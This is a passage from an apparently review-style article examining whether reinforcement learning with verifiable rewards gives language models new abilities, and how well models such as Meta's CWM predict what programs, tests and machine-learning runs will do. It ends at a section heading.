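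Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter score. Their CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before answering) are correct. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024.

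The hand check covered only about thirty problems per model, and the automated judge may have graded the base model's untidy write-ups more harshly than the trained model's cleaner ones. Yue and colleagues also report the same crossover in programming, where luck is a poor explanation because a program can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by accident. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Wen and colleagues maintain that RLVR can extend the range of problems models solve in both coding and mathematics.

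Wen and colleagues also offer an argument for why a reward for the answer alone should improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a correct answer and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. With large enough groups of attempts, GRPO's average advantage is

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning and −p(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning,

where p is the share of attempts that reason soundly and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β, sound reasoning becomes more common. If p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, for example, the average advantages are +1.46 and −0.36.

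The same algebra applies to prediction, although Wen and colleagues do not use it that way. Let α be the pass rate of attempts that correctly predict what an edit will do, and β the pass rate of the rest. The gap α − β may be large when an agent cannot run the tests and has to rely on foresight, but an agent that can run them freely will usually find and fix its mistakes, which brings β closer to α. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.85, the average advantage of foresight falls from 1.46 to 0.12, so RLVR would do little to encourage prediction.

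The argument also treats all flawed reasoning as one group. A shortcut that nearly always gives the right answer will have a positive advantage, no matter how bad flawed reasoning is on average.

### Longer training and the problems it neglects

Another reply, made by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) in *ProRL*, is that Yue and colleagues' models had not trained for long enough. According to the summary by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

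But more training can have the opposite effect. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. Between the 5th pass and the 20th, its average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

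They attribute the fall to which problems the model trains on. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of eight will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, since the chance of failing every time is (7/8)^256, or about 10^−15. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's output on the solutions it already produces most often, which can make it lose solutions to other problems. By the end of the run, 64% of the training was on problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16%.

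If this is right, a falling pass@256 does not show that the model learned nothing new, because losses on some problems could hide gains on others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. The trained model solved some of them, but it failed a larger number of problems that the base model had solved. Some of these changes would happen by chance without any training. A model with a 1 in 500 chance of solving a problem fails 256 straight attempts 60% of the time, and may well succeed in the next 256.

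Their other experiment is harder to explain by chance. They updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Standard GRPO would skip such problems, so the researchers gave every failed attempt a negative reward. The model therefore never trained on a correct solution. The penalty made the sampled mistakes less likely, which raised the probability of everything else the model might write, including solutions that had been too rare to find. The gain counts as an expansion of ability when measured by pass@256, but it clearly came from reweighting outputs the model could already produce.

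A full training method built on this idea concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. The trained model roughly matched the base model's pass@256 on the two hard benchmarks, scoring 81.1% against 80.9% on one and 78.5% for both on the other. On AIME 2025, it reached 63.3% against the base model's 53.3%, a difference of three problems out of thirty.

Having a success to learn from is not always enough either. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, looked at problems that three small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. Of the problems the models solved at least once during training, they never improved on roughly half. Replaying the rare successes did not help, and neither did loosening GRPO's limits on how far the model may change. The correct answers to these problems often came with incoherent reasoning, and the updates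 from these problems had little in common with the updates from others. Extensive mid-training made the updates for difficult problems more alike, which suggests that the missing knowledge has to come from an earlier stage. These results evidently contradict a simple reweighting account, which predicts that a model can learn to get right reliably anything it sometimes gets right.

### Known steps in new combinations

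Nobody knows everything in an ordinary language model's pretraining data, so a skill that appears after RLVR may have been there already. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to control for this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first trained a model on separate functions such as f and g and withheld the combination f(g(x)). The model then learned to combine the functions through reinforcement learning, and the skill carried over to new settings. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that the model may already have learned a good deal about combining functions in general from its ordinary pretraining.

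In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) used a similar design to study when this kind of learning works. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134. Each problem needs two to four operations, including both F and G, and the verifier checks every intermediate string. Qu taught small models different parts of the task, tested them on 150 new problems with 64 attempts at each problem, and then gave them all the same GRPO training. These were the results for Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters:

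| Taught before GRPO | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% | 3.3% | 17.2% | 37.6% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |

Qu distinguishes three regimes. In the amplification regime, the model already produces complete solutions, and RLVR makes them more frequent. In the composition-limited regime, the model can carry out each step but rarely or never combines them. In the acquisition-limited regime, it lacks some of the steps. The model that knew F and G separately was composition-limited. It performed each operation perfectly but learned nothing from GRPO, because it never produced a complete solution to reward. A hundred worked combinations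 were enough for it to start learning.

Gemma-3-1B, another small model, did learn to combine F and G without any worked examples, going from 0% to 48% at pass@1. Before GRPO, it had solved none of the 150 test problems, but its training logs showed that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems (0.3%) at least once in 64 attempts. It was able to learn the skill because of these few successes.

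These strings are also a small test of world models. The string is the state, F and G are the actions, and a model that performs both perfectly has an exact transition model for a single step. But it could not work out the result of two steps in a row. An agent could similarly predict the effect of each of its commands and still fail to predict the result of a short script. When GRPO worked here, it trained the model to chain its predictions, which planning requires. The conditions were unusually favourable, since the model had to write out the intermediate states and the verifier checked each one, whereas a coding agent's verifier usually checks only the final result.

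Testing a model's predictions about isolated actions may miss knowledge that the model can use during a task. In Qu's results, the model that learned G only from worked combinations scored 0% when asked to apply G by itself, yet used it correctly inside some complete solutions.

### Shortcuts absent from pretraining

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown pretraining by training a small network from scratch on an artificial language. The language's rules expand a letter into a short string or contract the string back into the letter. For example, one rule contracts "ae" to "c" and another contracts "bc" to "a". Pretraining consisted of random sequences of these single steps. The network then had to contract a long word to the single letter it came from, and it received a reward only for a readable record that ended in the right letter. It could write only 256 tokens, which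 was too few to solve the harder problems by single steps.

Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained network solved only 14 of 80 test problems and none at the two hardest levels. After GRPO training, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had begun to merge steps, for example by rewriting "bae" directly as "a" instead of first rewriting it as "bc". The researchers knew every rule, so they could check these shortcuts, and most were valid. Single steps were more common early in training, but merged steps overtook them after about 12,500 updates. By then, the network was reusing many shortcuts it had found earlier.

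Training the network to imitate its own successful attempts improved it faster at first, but then stalled and produced many more invalid shortcuts. Imitation copies everything in a successful attempt, including mistakes that happened to do no harm. GRPO also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so mistakes that are more common in the failures become rarer.

The pretraining data also mattered. The network learned few shortcuts unless the data contained contractions one after another. The same number of contractions scattered among other steps did not have the same effect.

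The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the length limit, but rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four harder levels, with 16 attempts each. All of these solutions used a valid shortcut. In 7 of 9 circuits, the model also simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, a shortcut that no demonstration had shown and no training problem had required.

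This is the strongest evidence here that RLVR can build something new, but the model could already solve the short circuits one gate at a time, so with a higher length limit it might have solved many of the long ones too. Training taught it to do several steps at once. In terms of world models, it learned to state the result of a sequence of actions without working through the states in between. These artificial tasks are much easier to predict than a code repository, though, because their rules never change and nothing in them is hidden from the model.

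### A search agent trained on 200 questions

Yue and colleagues suggested that training over many turns of interaction might overcome the limits they found. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* with a measure they call PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use the environment at most T times. Extra attempts cannot always make up for too few interactions. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent has to look up the director's name before it can search for the nationality.

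The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gave it a tool that searches ten paragraphs per question, two of them relevant. They trained one copy of the model with SFT on 200 expert search sessions and another with GRPO on the same 200 questions for 1,000 steps. They then gave each model 64 attempts at 100 questions of each kind. The models could search up to five times per attempt, except in mathematics, where they had no tool. The SFT and GRPO training included no mathematics.

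| Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | Base model | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparing two named things | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two-step questions | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the two-step questions, the gap between the GRPO-trained model and the base model widened as k grew, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend what an agent can do.

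The numbers are too small to support this firmly. GRPO solved five two-step questions that the base model had never solved and missed one that the base model had solved. If training had no real effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The evidence for a difference between GRPO and SFT is stronger. GRPO solved nine questions that SFT missed, and SFT solved one that GRPO missed. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But this was the most uneven of several comparisons, and a sign test on one pair of trained models cannot show whether a second training run would give the same result.

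Other results suggest considerable noise. The SFT model solved five more mathematics problems than the base model, although its training contained no mathematics. The GRPO model solved only 78 two-step questions after 850 training steps, one more than the base model, and reached 81 at step 1,000. On a single attempt it did slightly worse than the base model, at 33.5% against 36.3%, which is odd because GRPO trains models to succeed on single attempts.

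Guessing may also have contributed. With no searches allowed, the SFT model got 67 of the 100 comparison questions right at least once, while the base model got 6. A comparison question normally names both candidates, so a model that guesses will soon name the right one. Two-step questions are harder to guess, but the GRPO model still solved 9 of them without searching, compared with 3 for the base model.

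Zhai and colleagues read the attempts at the five gained questions and found that the base model usually retrieved the right first paragraph but then mishandled it, for instance by rephrasing its first question or picking the wrong name to search for next. The GRPO model copied the right name into its second search. The researchers attribute the improvement to reweighting, since GRPO favoured strategies that the base model already had. An agent can therefore start solving new questions within a given number of attempts because it uses its existing strategies more often.

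### New tasks with the same skills

*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) reports a larger expansion in agents that search document collections. The researchers trained the open model GLM 4.5 Air with their own reinforcement-learning method. One version learned to write biomedical reports, which earn partial marks for the expected facts they contain. After three rounds of training, the better of its two attempts scored higher on average than the best of sixteen attempts by the base model.

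Another version learned to find a person or thing that satisfies several conditions at once. The researchers had left out of its training the questions that the base model failed in all 16 attempts. The trained version answered 37.2% of these in some but not all of 16 attempts. No question went from always solved to never solved.

The comparisons stop at 16 attempts, but the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found often came at tens or hundreds of attempts. If the base model answers a question correctly once in 50 attempts, it has a 72% chance of failing to solve it in 16. It would then have a 28% chance of solving it in another 16 without any training, so the 37.2% is less impressive than it first appears. The improvement at every k up to 16 is still more than chance would produce, and it makes the agent much more useful even if the base model would catch up with more attempts.

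When the agent's record of its search grows too long, it writes a summary and continues from that. Having the trained model write the summaries while the base model searched raised the score from 0.44 to 0.54. The score rose only to 0.46 when the trained model searched and the base model wrote the summaries. These summaries are a written form of state representation, so most of the improvement came from keeping better track of what the agent had found, not from predicting what a search would return.

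Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, looked for new skills directly. They trained Qwen3-8B first on 78,000 demonstrations and then with GRPO on about 3,500 terminal tasks. The GRPO stage raised its average score on four benchmarks from 12.5% to 19.4%. GPT-5.4 then labeled the agent's attempts at 589 tasks before and after GRPO by which of 60 skills they showed, such as searching text with a command or installing a package. Skills that were rare before GRPO mostly stayed rare, and skills that had tended to appear together still did, with a correlation of 0.83 between the patterns before and after. But the sets of skills the agent used on particular tasks changed a lot, with a corresponding correlation of only 0.27.

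Yao and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly changed how the agent chose and combined skills it already had. The difference between the two correlations probably exaggerates this effect. The pattern of which skills appear together is averaged over 589 tasks, while the skills used on any one task come from a single attempt and would vary between attempts even if the model were unchanged. The analysis also used a fixed list of 60 skills, so it could not detect skills outside that list.

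Gains on kinds of task the agent wasn't trained on are better evidence that reward training makes existing abilities more reliable. After GRPO training on only debugging and system administration, the agent's success rate rose from 29% to 48% on data-processing tasks and from 46% to 58% on numerical tasks. It is unlikely to have learned data processing from debugging tasks, and more plausibly picked up general habits, such as not repeating a command that has already failed. How the agent behaved over an attempt also predicted success better than which skills it used.

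Even so, a habit that accompanies success may not cause it. Successful agents more often checked their work before finishing, so the researchers rewarded checking directly. The agent then checked more often, but its scores did not improve. Penalising repetition did improve its scores.

The two studies are compatible, because the Databricks researchers counted solved tasks and Yao and colleagues counted the skills used to solve them. An agent can solve new tasks by using familiar commands in a better order, much as Qu's models solved new problems with the two operations they already knew. RLVR seems to add such abilities when the model already has the necessary skills and occasionally combines them on its own. The evidence that it teaches missing skills is much weaker. Because RLVR is expensive, nearly all of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they may not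 show what much longer training does to the largest models.

### What a new ability implies about prediction

An agent can gain a new ability without gaining a better world model. The search agent that learned to copy the right name into its second query did not need to predict what the search would return, and an agent that stops repeating failed commands only has to remember that they failed. Shrivastava and colleagues' terminal agents solved many more tasks after GRPO, but their predictions of terminal output hardly changed.

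Prediction can contribute to the gains from RLVR even when the training adds no new ability. Suppose a base model works out the consequences of an edit in one out of eight attempts at the page-count bug, and in seven out of eight after RLVR. Its pass@64 hardly changes, because the base model would almost certainly have solved the bug at least once in 64 attempts, so by that measure RLVR has added no new ability. But the agent now predicts the results of its edits routinely instead of occasionally, and it succeeds more often as a result.

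Reweighting can thus turn a world model the agent seldom uses into one that guides most of its actions. An evaluator cannot use pass@k to distinguish this from a change in habits that involves no prediction, and so has to test prediction directly before and after training.

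## How well models predict what a program will do

Code is one of the few domains where evaluators can check a model's predictions exactly. They show the model a program and its input, ask what the program will do, and then run the program to see whether the model was right. Most such tests use ordinary language models, which learned whatever they know about execution as a by-product of other training. Meta trained a model explicitly to predict execution, which provides a comparison for the ordinary models.

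### A model trained on execution traces

Meta's Code World Model (CWM), released in September 2025, is an open language model with 32 billion parameters. *CWM* (2025) argues that mastering programming requires knowing what code does when it runs as well as what it looks like. After ordinary pretraining on 8 trillion tokens, Meta mid-trained the model on another 5 trillion, 30% of which recorded actions and their results.

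Some of these records were execution traces. The developers ran over 120 million Python functions on generated inputs and recorded the local variables before each line. They also traced solutions to contest problems and the unit tests of thousands of repositories. The other records were 3 million trajectories in which older language models tried to fix bugs inside containers. The developers kept the failed attempts so that CWM would learn how an environment responds whether or not the agent succeeds. They trained CWM to predict those responses too, but skipped a random half because so many were alike. This stage directly trained CWM to predict the next observation, which plain GRPO does not do.

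SFT came next, followed by reinforcement learning on software engineering, contest programming and mathematics together. The algorithm was a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. On software tasks, the agent had up to 128 turns. Its reward was 1 for a patch that passed the hidden tests, 0 for one that failed but resembled the real fix, and −1 for any other.

To see what a trace contains, take a short function that adds a list of prices to a delivery fee:

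```
def total(prices, fee):
    cost = fee
    for p in prices:
        cost = cost + p
    return cost
```

For the call `total([4, 7], 2)`, the trace, slightly simplified, runs as follows.

| Variables that have just changed | Line that runs next |
|---|---|
| prices = [4, 7], fee = 2 | `def total(prices, fee):` |
| none | `cost = fee` |
| cost = 2 | `for p in prices:` |
| p = 4 | `cost = cost + p` |
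| cost = 6 | `for p in prices:` |
| p = 7 | `cost = cost + p` |
| cost = 13 | `for p in prices:` |
| none | `return cost` |

The function then returns 13. Each row gives a state and an action, and the next row gives the resulting state, so a model that can write the table correctly has a transition model for this small world. The model also has to work out which line runs next, because the program determines the actions. The traces record only local variables, not global variables, outside effects such as written files, or the time and memory each line used.

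### What the traces and the rewards contributed

CWM predicts what short programs will return very well. CRUXEval, a 2024 benchmark by Alex Gu and colleagues, tests whether a model can predict the output of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long, for a given input. CWM answered 94.3% correctly when it reasoned in words and 87.7% when it wrote out the full trace. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real GitHub issues from 12 Python projects, CWM fixed 53.9% of the issues in a single attempt. It fixed 65.8% when it wrote 16 candidate patches and chose among them using existing tests and tests it wrote itself. Both SWE-bench scores were strong for an open model of its size in 2025.

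To measure the effect of each kind of data, the developers mid-trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models on different data and then fine-tuned them without reinforcement learning.

| Mid-training data | CRUXEval outputs predicted | SWE-bench Verified issues fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No special data | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| GitHub pull requests | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
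| Pull requests, traces and container trajectories | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Training on the traces made the model much better at predicting what programs would do, but no better at fixing them. Shrivastava and colleagues' terminal agents showed the reverse pattern, so prediction and success can evidently improve separately. The result in the table may arise because an agent fixing a repository can run the code, so it gains little from simulating it. Or a model may need reinforcement learning before it starts to use its predictions, and this experiment ended before that stage.

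The container trajectories added 3.7 points, or about 18 issues out of 500. These trajectories contain both the agent's actions and the environment's responses, so the gain could come from imitating the actions, predicting the responses, or both.

For the full-size model, the developers report CRUXEval scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| How the model answered | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
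| Directly | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Directly, in the trace format | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| By reasoning in words | 83.3% | 94.3% |
| By writing the full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |

Reinforcement learning improved the model's predictions only when the model could reason first. The model was never rewarded for predicting a program's output, so the 11-point gain is a by-product of training on other tasks. It may have learned to apply its knowledge of single lines more carefully over many lines, without learning more about what each line does. The comparison is imperfect because the developers sampled answers differently before and after reinforcement learning, and because a third of the data in that stage trained the model to imitate earlier material, which may have kept the trace scores from falling.

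This result also suggests a gap in Shrivastava and colleagues' prediction test, which did not let the model reason before the terminal output. The same test might well have shown no improvement in CWM either.

Over the first 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning on software tasks, the share of attempts in which CWM ran any tests rose from 57% to 74%. Sometimes the model predicted the results first. In one example that the developers chose, it wrote a solution to a contest problem, worked out what the program should print for several short strings, and then ran the program to check its predictions.

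Trace training gave no visible advantage on the more abstract question of whether a program will ever stop. With reasoning, CWM and Qwen3-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, both judged about 94% of 230 small programs correctly. Without reasoning, CWM got 37%, less than it would have scored by answering that every program stops.

### Where the simulation breaks down

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined CWM's mistakes by having it write full traces. Some runs failed because CWM writes out the state after every line, so a long loop can use up its token budget before the program ends. This happened in 4.1% of runs on HumanEval, a set of hand-written problems, and 0.8% on CRUXEval.

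Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs on CRUXEval but 73% of the failures. To find out why, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another and changed only the type of data. With non-string types such as numbers, lists and sets, CWM was right on all 70 programs that nested functions five deep. With strings, its accuracy fell from 75% at two functions deep to 25% at five. It had scored about 95% on the same string functions one at a time, so if errors were independent, it would have scored about 79% at five.

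Rahmani attributes this to the way language models split text into tokens. The separator `-.` is a single token on its own, but in `a-.-.b` the characters group differently and that token never appears. A model therefore can't find the separator by matching tokens when asked to split the text there. This explanation fits the errors, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. Nested string functions also produce longer and more unusual text than single ones, which would be harder to handle however it was split into tokens.

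Rahmani then tested long programs in which every line reshuffles the values of five variables. CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, usually because the model wrote down the wrong next line, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, CWM kept track of the state much better. It still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 lines, or roughly one mistake in 1,200 steps.

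So CWM has an excellent transition model for these programs, and it fails because it loses track of its position in the text. Keeping track of the steps is easier for an agent, because it chooses its own commands. But an agent predicting what a script will do faces the same problem as CWM, because the script determines the steps.

CWM also has to write every intermediate step to reach a later one. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes models that can skip these steps. They learn to predict the program's state after a debugger command, such as running to a chosen line, and can also work backwards.

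### Misleading names and comments

CRUXEval was the main early test for models without special training. REval, which followed soon after, tested whether models could predict the steps leading to the output: which lines run, what value a variable holds after a given line, and which statement comes next. Both used short functions, and neither could easily show whether a model followed the code or guessed from its appearance.

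*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang et al., 2025) separated these possibilities by changing the appearance of programs without changing their results. It tested 17 models, which had to answer without reasoning, on CRUXEval and on 479 questions about human-written solutions from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. Replacing meaningful names with generic ones lowered accuracy by 8.2 points on the human-written programs but by only 2.4 points on CRUXEval, where every function is already called `f`. Adding false comments, which Python ignores, lowered accuracy by about 13 points overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models tested, scored 73.8% on the human-written programs, but 32 points less when a comment gave a plausible but wrong hint about the result.

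A system that simulated each line would give the same answer with or without the comments. These models evidently mixed simulation with guesswork and relied on English wherever it was available. Three reasoning models were more robust to most changes, but they used two to three times as many tokens to resolve the contradictions. One of them, QwQ-32B, sometimes got stuck and wrote more than 12,000 unnecessary tokens.

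*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) reports a related weakness in open coding models. The researchers gave the models formal rules for a programming language and asked whether a program would run or violate a rule. Accuracy dropped sharply when the rules were changed, such as by swapping the meanings of keywords, and the models tended to rely on the language they knew from pretraining. This is weak evidence that the models lack a world model of ordinary code, since a person who understands a language would also make mistakes if its keywords were swapped. It does show that the models' knowledge depends on familiar languages rather than on applying whatever rules they are given.

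### Tests, time and memory in real repositories

An agent working on a repository needs to predict more than the return value of a short function. In *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* (JetBrains Research, June 2026), Bogomolov and Zharov tried to measure how well models make some of these other predictions. They took 435 cases from SWE-bench Verified, using tests that failed before a bug fix and passed after it, and recorded how the tests behaved on both versions.

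Each model was given the test file and an excerpt of the project that included all the code the test would run. It could not execute anything, and had to predict whether the test would pass, how long it would take and its peak memory use. It also had to rank the functions and lines that would use the most time and memory. Each model was also told to include two to four sentences of reasoning with its answers.

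The table gives the results for all twelve models. Precision is the share of predicted failures that were real, recall is the share of real failures that the model predicted, and F1 combines the two. The last two columns give the average error as a factor, converted from the logarithmic scale that Bogomolov and Zharov used. A factor of 10 means a typical guess was ten times too high or too low.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time, off by | Memory, off by |
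|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 4.9× | 5.4× |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 8.8× | 6.2× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 22× | 5.7× |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 12× | 15× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 15× | 6.8× |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 12× | 6.7× |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 7.8× | 4.3× |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 3.8× | 3.7× |
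| CWM | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 65× | 10× |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 42× | 8.1× |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 10× | 7.4× |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 20× | 5.3× |

Nearly every model predicted too many passes. The precision and recall figures are all consistent with 200 failing tests among the 435 cases. If that total is right, GPT-5.5 correctly predicted 147 failures and wrongly predicted only two, while Qwen3-30B correctly predicted five. Predicting that every test fails would give an F1 of 0.63, higher than the score of every model except GPT-5.5. The low scores therefore reflect a strong bias toward predicting passes as well as a lack of knowledge. GPT-5.4, for instance, was almost always right when it predicted a failure.

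Bogomolov and Zharov suggest that the models follow what the code appears to mean, which Lam and colleagues also found. A buggy function usually has a sensible name and looks as if it works. This bias would be a problem for an agent, because its own faulty edits would look reasonable to it too. GPT-5.5 is a large exception. To predict a failure, it had to find a real bug in a large codebase without a bug report. The projects and their fixes are public, though, so it may have remembered some of them.

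All the models overestimated memory use, and all except CWM overestimated running time. Their guesses varied less than the true values. In 247 cases, CWM gave a running time of zero, with a note that the real one could not be calculated. While running the study, the researchers noticed that the Claude model supervising their experiments always predicted that a run would take about 20 minutes, whether it took seven minutes or two hours.

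Models did worst at ranking the functions and lines that use the most time or memory. The best models put the slowest function among their top five guesses about 17% of the time and the slowest line about 11% of the time. For memory, the best results were about 15% for functions and 9% for lines. Most of the functions and lines that the models named did not run during the test. The models also had to give each line's exact number, but the prompt template shows no line numbers, so some of the errors may come from miscounting.

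CWM did worse than Qwen3-30B, a model of similar size without CWM's trace training, on time, memory and nearly all the rankings, although it caught many more failing tests. Its training explains much of this, because the traces showed how local variables change from line to line but included nothing about time or memory use. Knowing exactly what a program will compute evidently does not give a model much idea of how long the program will take or how much memory it will use.

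### Whether these tests are fair

One objection to the JetBrains study is that nobody needs the skill it tested. An engineer who wants to know how long a test takes will run it, and few could guess its peak memory within a factor of four. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether the models are worse than people. It also didn't compare the models with a fixed guess, such as the median running time, which might have beaten several of them. The objection is weaker for predicting test failures, since programmers often read a change and judge whether it will break something, and weaker still when running the code is slow.

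The models' limited room to think matters more. The prompt asked for a few sentences, and Bogomolov and Zharov do not report how much hidden reasoning each model did before answering. A later benchmark, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026), shows how large the effect of room to think can be. It tested newer models, without tools, on 400 cases, most of them difficult contest solutions. For each program, the models had to predict the final output for one input that gave a short run and another that gave a long run. They also had to predict the values of several variables at two points in the long run, one inside a loop and one just after it. In one program, the loop ran five times in the short run and 1,002 times in the long run.

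| Model and reasoning setting | Short run | Long run | Inside the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |

Reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score from about 25% to 75%. So these models can predict a good deal about hard programs, but mostly by working through them in writing. RLVR trains this kind of reasoning, so it could plausibly improve prediction a great deal even if prediction itself isn't rewarded, as it seems to have done for CWM. The benchmark can't confirm this because it compares settings of a finished model, not the same model before and after RLVR.

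GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted the final output of long runs more often than the values of variables partway through. It may sometimes have found the output by a shortcut, such as spotting a pattern in the input, without following each step. But the questions about variables were harder anyway, because they required several values to be right at once.

The same benchmark included a routine from NetworkX, a widely used Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and every other setting scored zero. One routine is weak evidence about library code in general, but the newer models had not solved the problem by October 2026. More recent ones would probably do better.

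### Predicting the results of machine-learning programs

Predicting the outcome of a machine-learning experiment would save time, because each run may involve hours of training. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict what a machine-learning program will print, including error messages, training logs and its final score. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 497,056 programs that AI agents had written for 17 data-science competitions. About half of these programs had crashed. The model's input is the code, a list of installed packages, a summary of the data and the time limit.

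Ko and colleagues then tested it on 1,700 new programs for the same competitions. They used another language model to check whether each predicted output matched the real one, and its labels agreed with human labels 96.7% of the time.

| | MLE-World | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | Copied from the most similar training program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed output | 77.9% | 41.1% | 28.0% |
| Type of error, if any | 86.4% | 57.2% | 41.1% |
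| Score within 5% of the true value | 78.1% | 18.6% | 55.6% |

The last column shows how much the model could have achieved by remembering its training data. Copying from that data gets over half of the scores about right, because different programs for one competition often score similarly. It rarely gets the printed output right, since changing one line can produce a completely different error. MLE-World therefore learned something about how these programs behave beyond their usual results.

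It was best at predicting errors that are visible in the code. It predicted every syntax error, but matched the real output for only 46% of the programs that ran out of time or were interrupted. To predict a timeout, a model must estimate the running time from the size of the data and the network, which is close to what proved so difficult in the JetBrains study.

Much of MLE-World's advantage was specific to the competitions it had trained on. On three competitions that Ko and colleagues left out of its training, its predictions matched 53.3% of outputs, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek. MLE-World was still more accurate despite being far smaller and using no reasoning, but its lead shrank from 37 points to 11. Training on half a million recorded runs apparently taught it a lot about the 17 environments they came from, but a modest amount about machine-learning programs in general.

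Ko and colleagues also gave the predictions to an agent that writes such programs. At each step the agent drafted four candidates, MLE-World predicted their outputs, and the agent ran only one. Five ways of choosing that candidate all raised the agent's average standing on the competition leaderboards, from the 45th percentile to between the 47th and the 52nd. They then let the agent skip real runs when MLE-World was confident, which cut the time spent on them by 30% to 40% compared with using the predictions alone. The best version reached the 55th percentile. These averages are noisy because they rest on three runs per competition, and picking the best of ten versions inflates the result.

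A smaller experiment tests more directly whether prediction causes success. Because MLE-World is a separate program, Ko and colleagues could disconnect it, as Ha and Schmidhuber did with their transition model. They ran three of the five methods from 150 identical starting points, with and without the predicted output. The average percentile rose with predictions for all three methods, from 13.0 to 15.4 for comparing candidates in pairs, from 10.4 to 15.3 for revising one candidate repeatedly, and from 14.0 to 20.6 for combining ideas from several. They give no margins of error for these differences. The agent's weights never changed, so the improvement came from access to a world model and not from the agent learning to predict.

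## Whether learning to predict consequences makes agents act better

Ko and colleagues improved an agent by connecting it to a separate program that predicts results. Other researchers train the agent itself to predict what its actions will do, hoping it will then choose better ones, and most report higher success rates. But extra training changes a model in several ways at once. A September 2026 audit found that agents improved almost as much when trained on the wrong observations.

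### Learning to predict before learning to act

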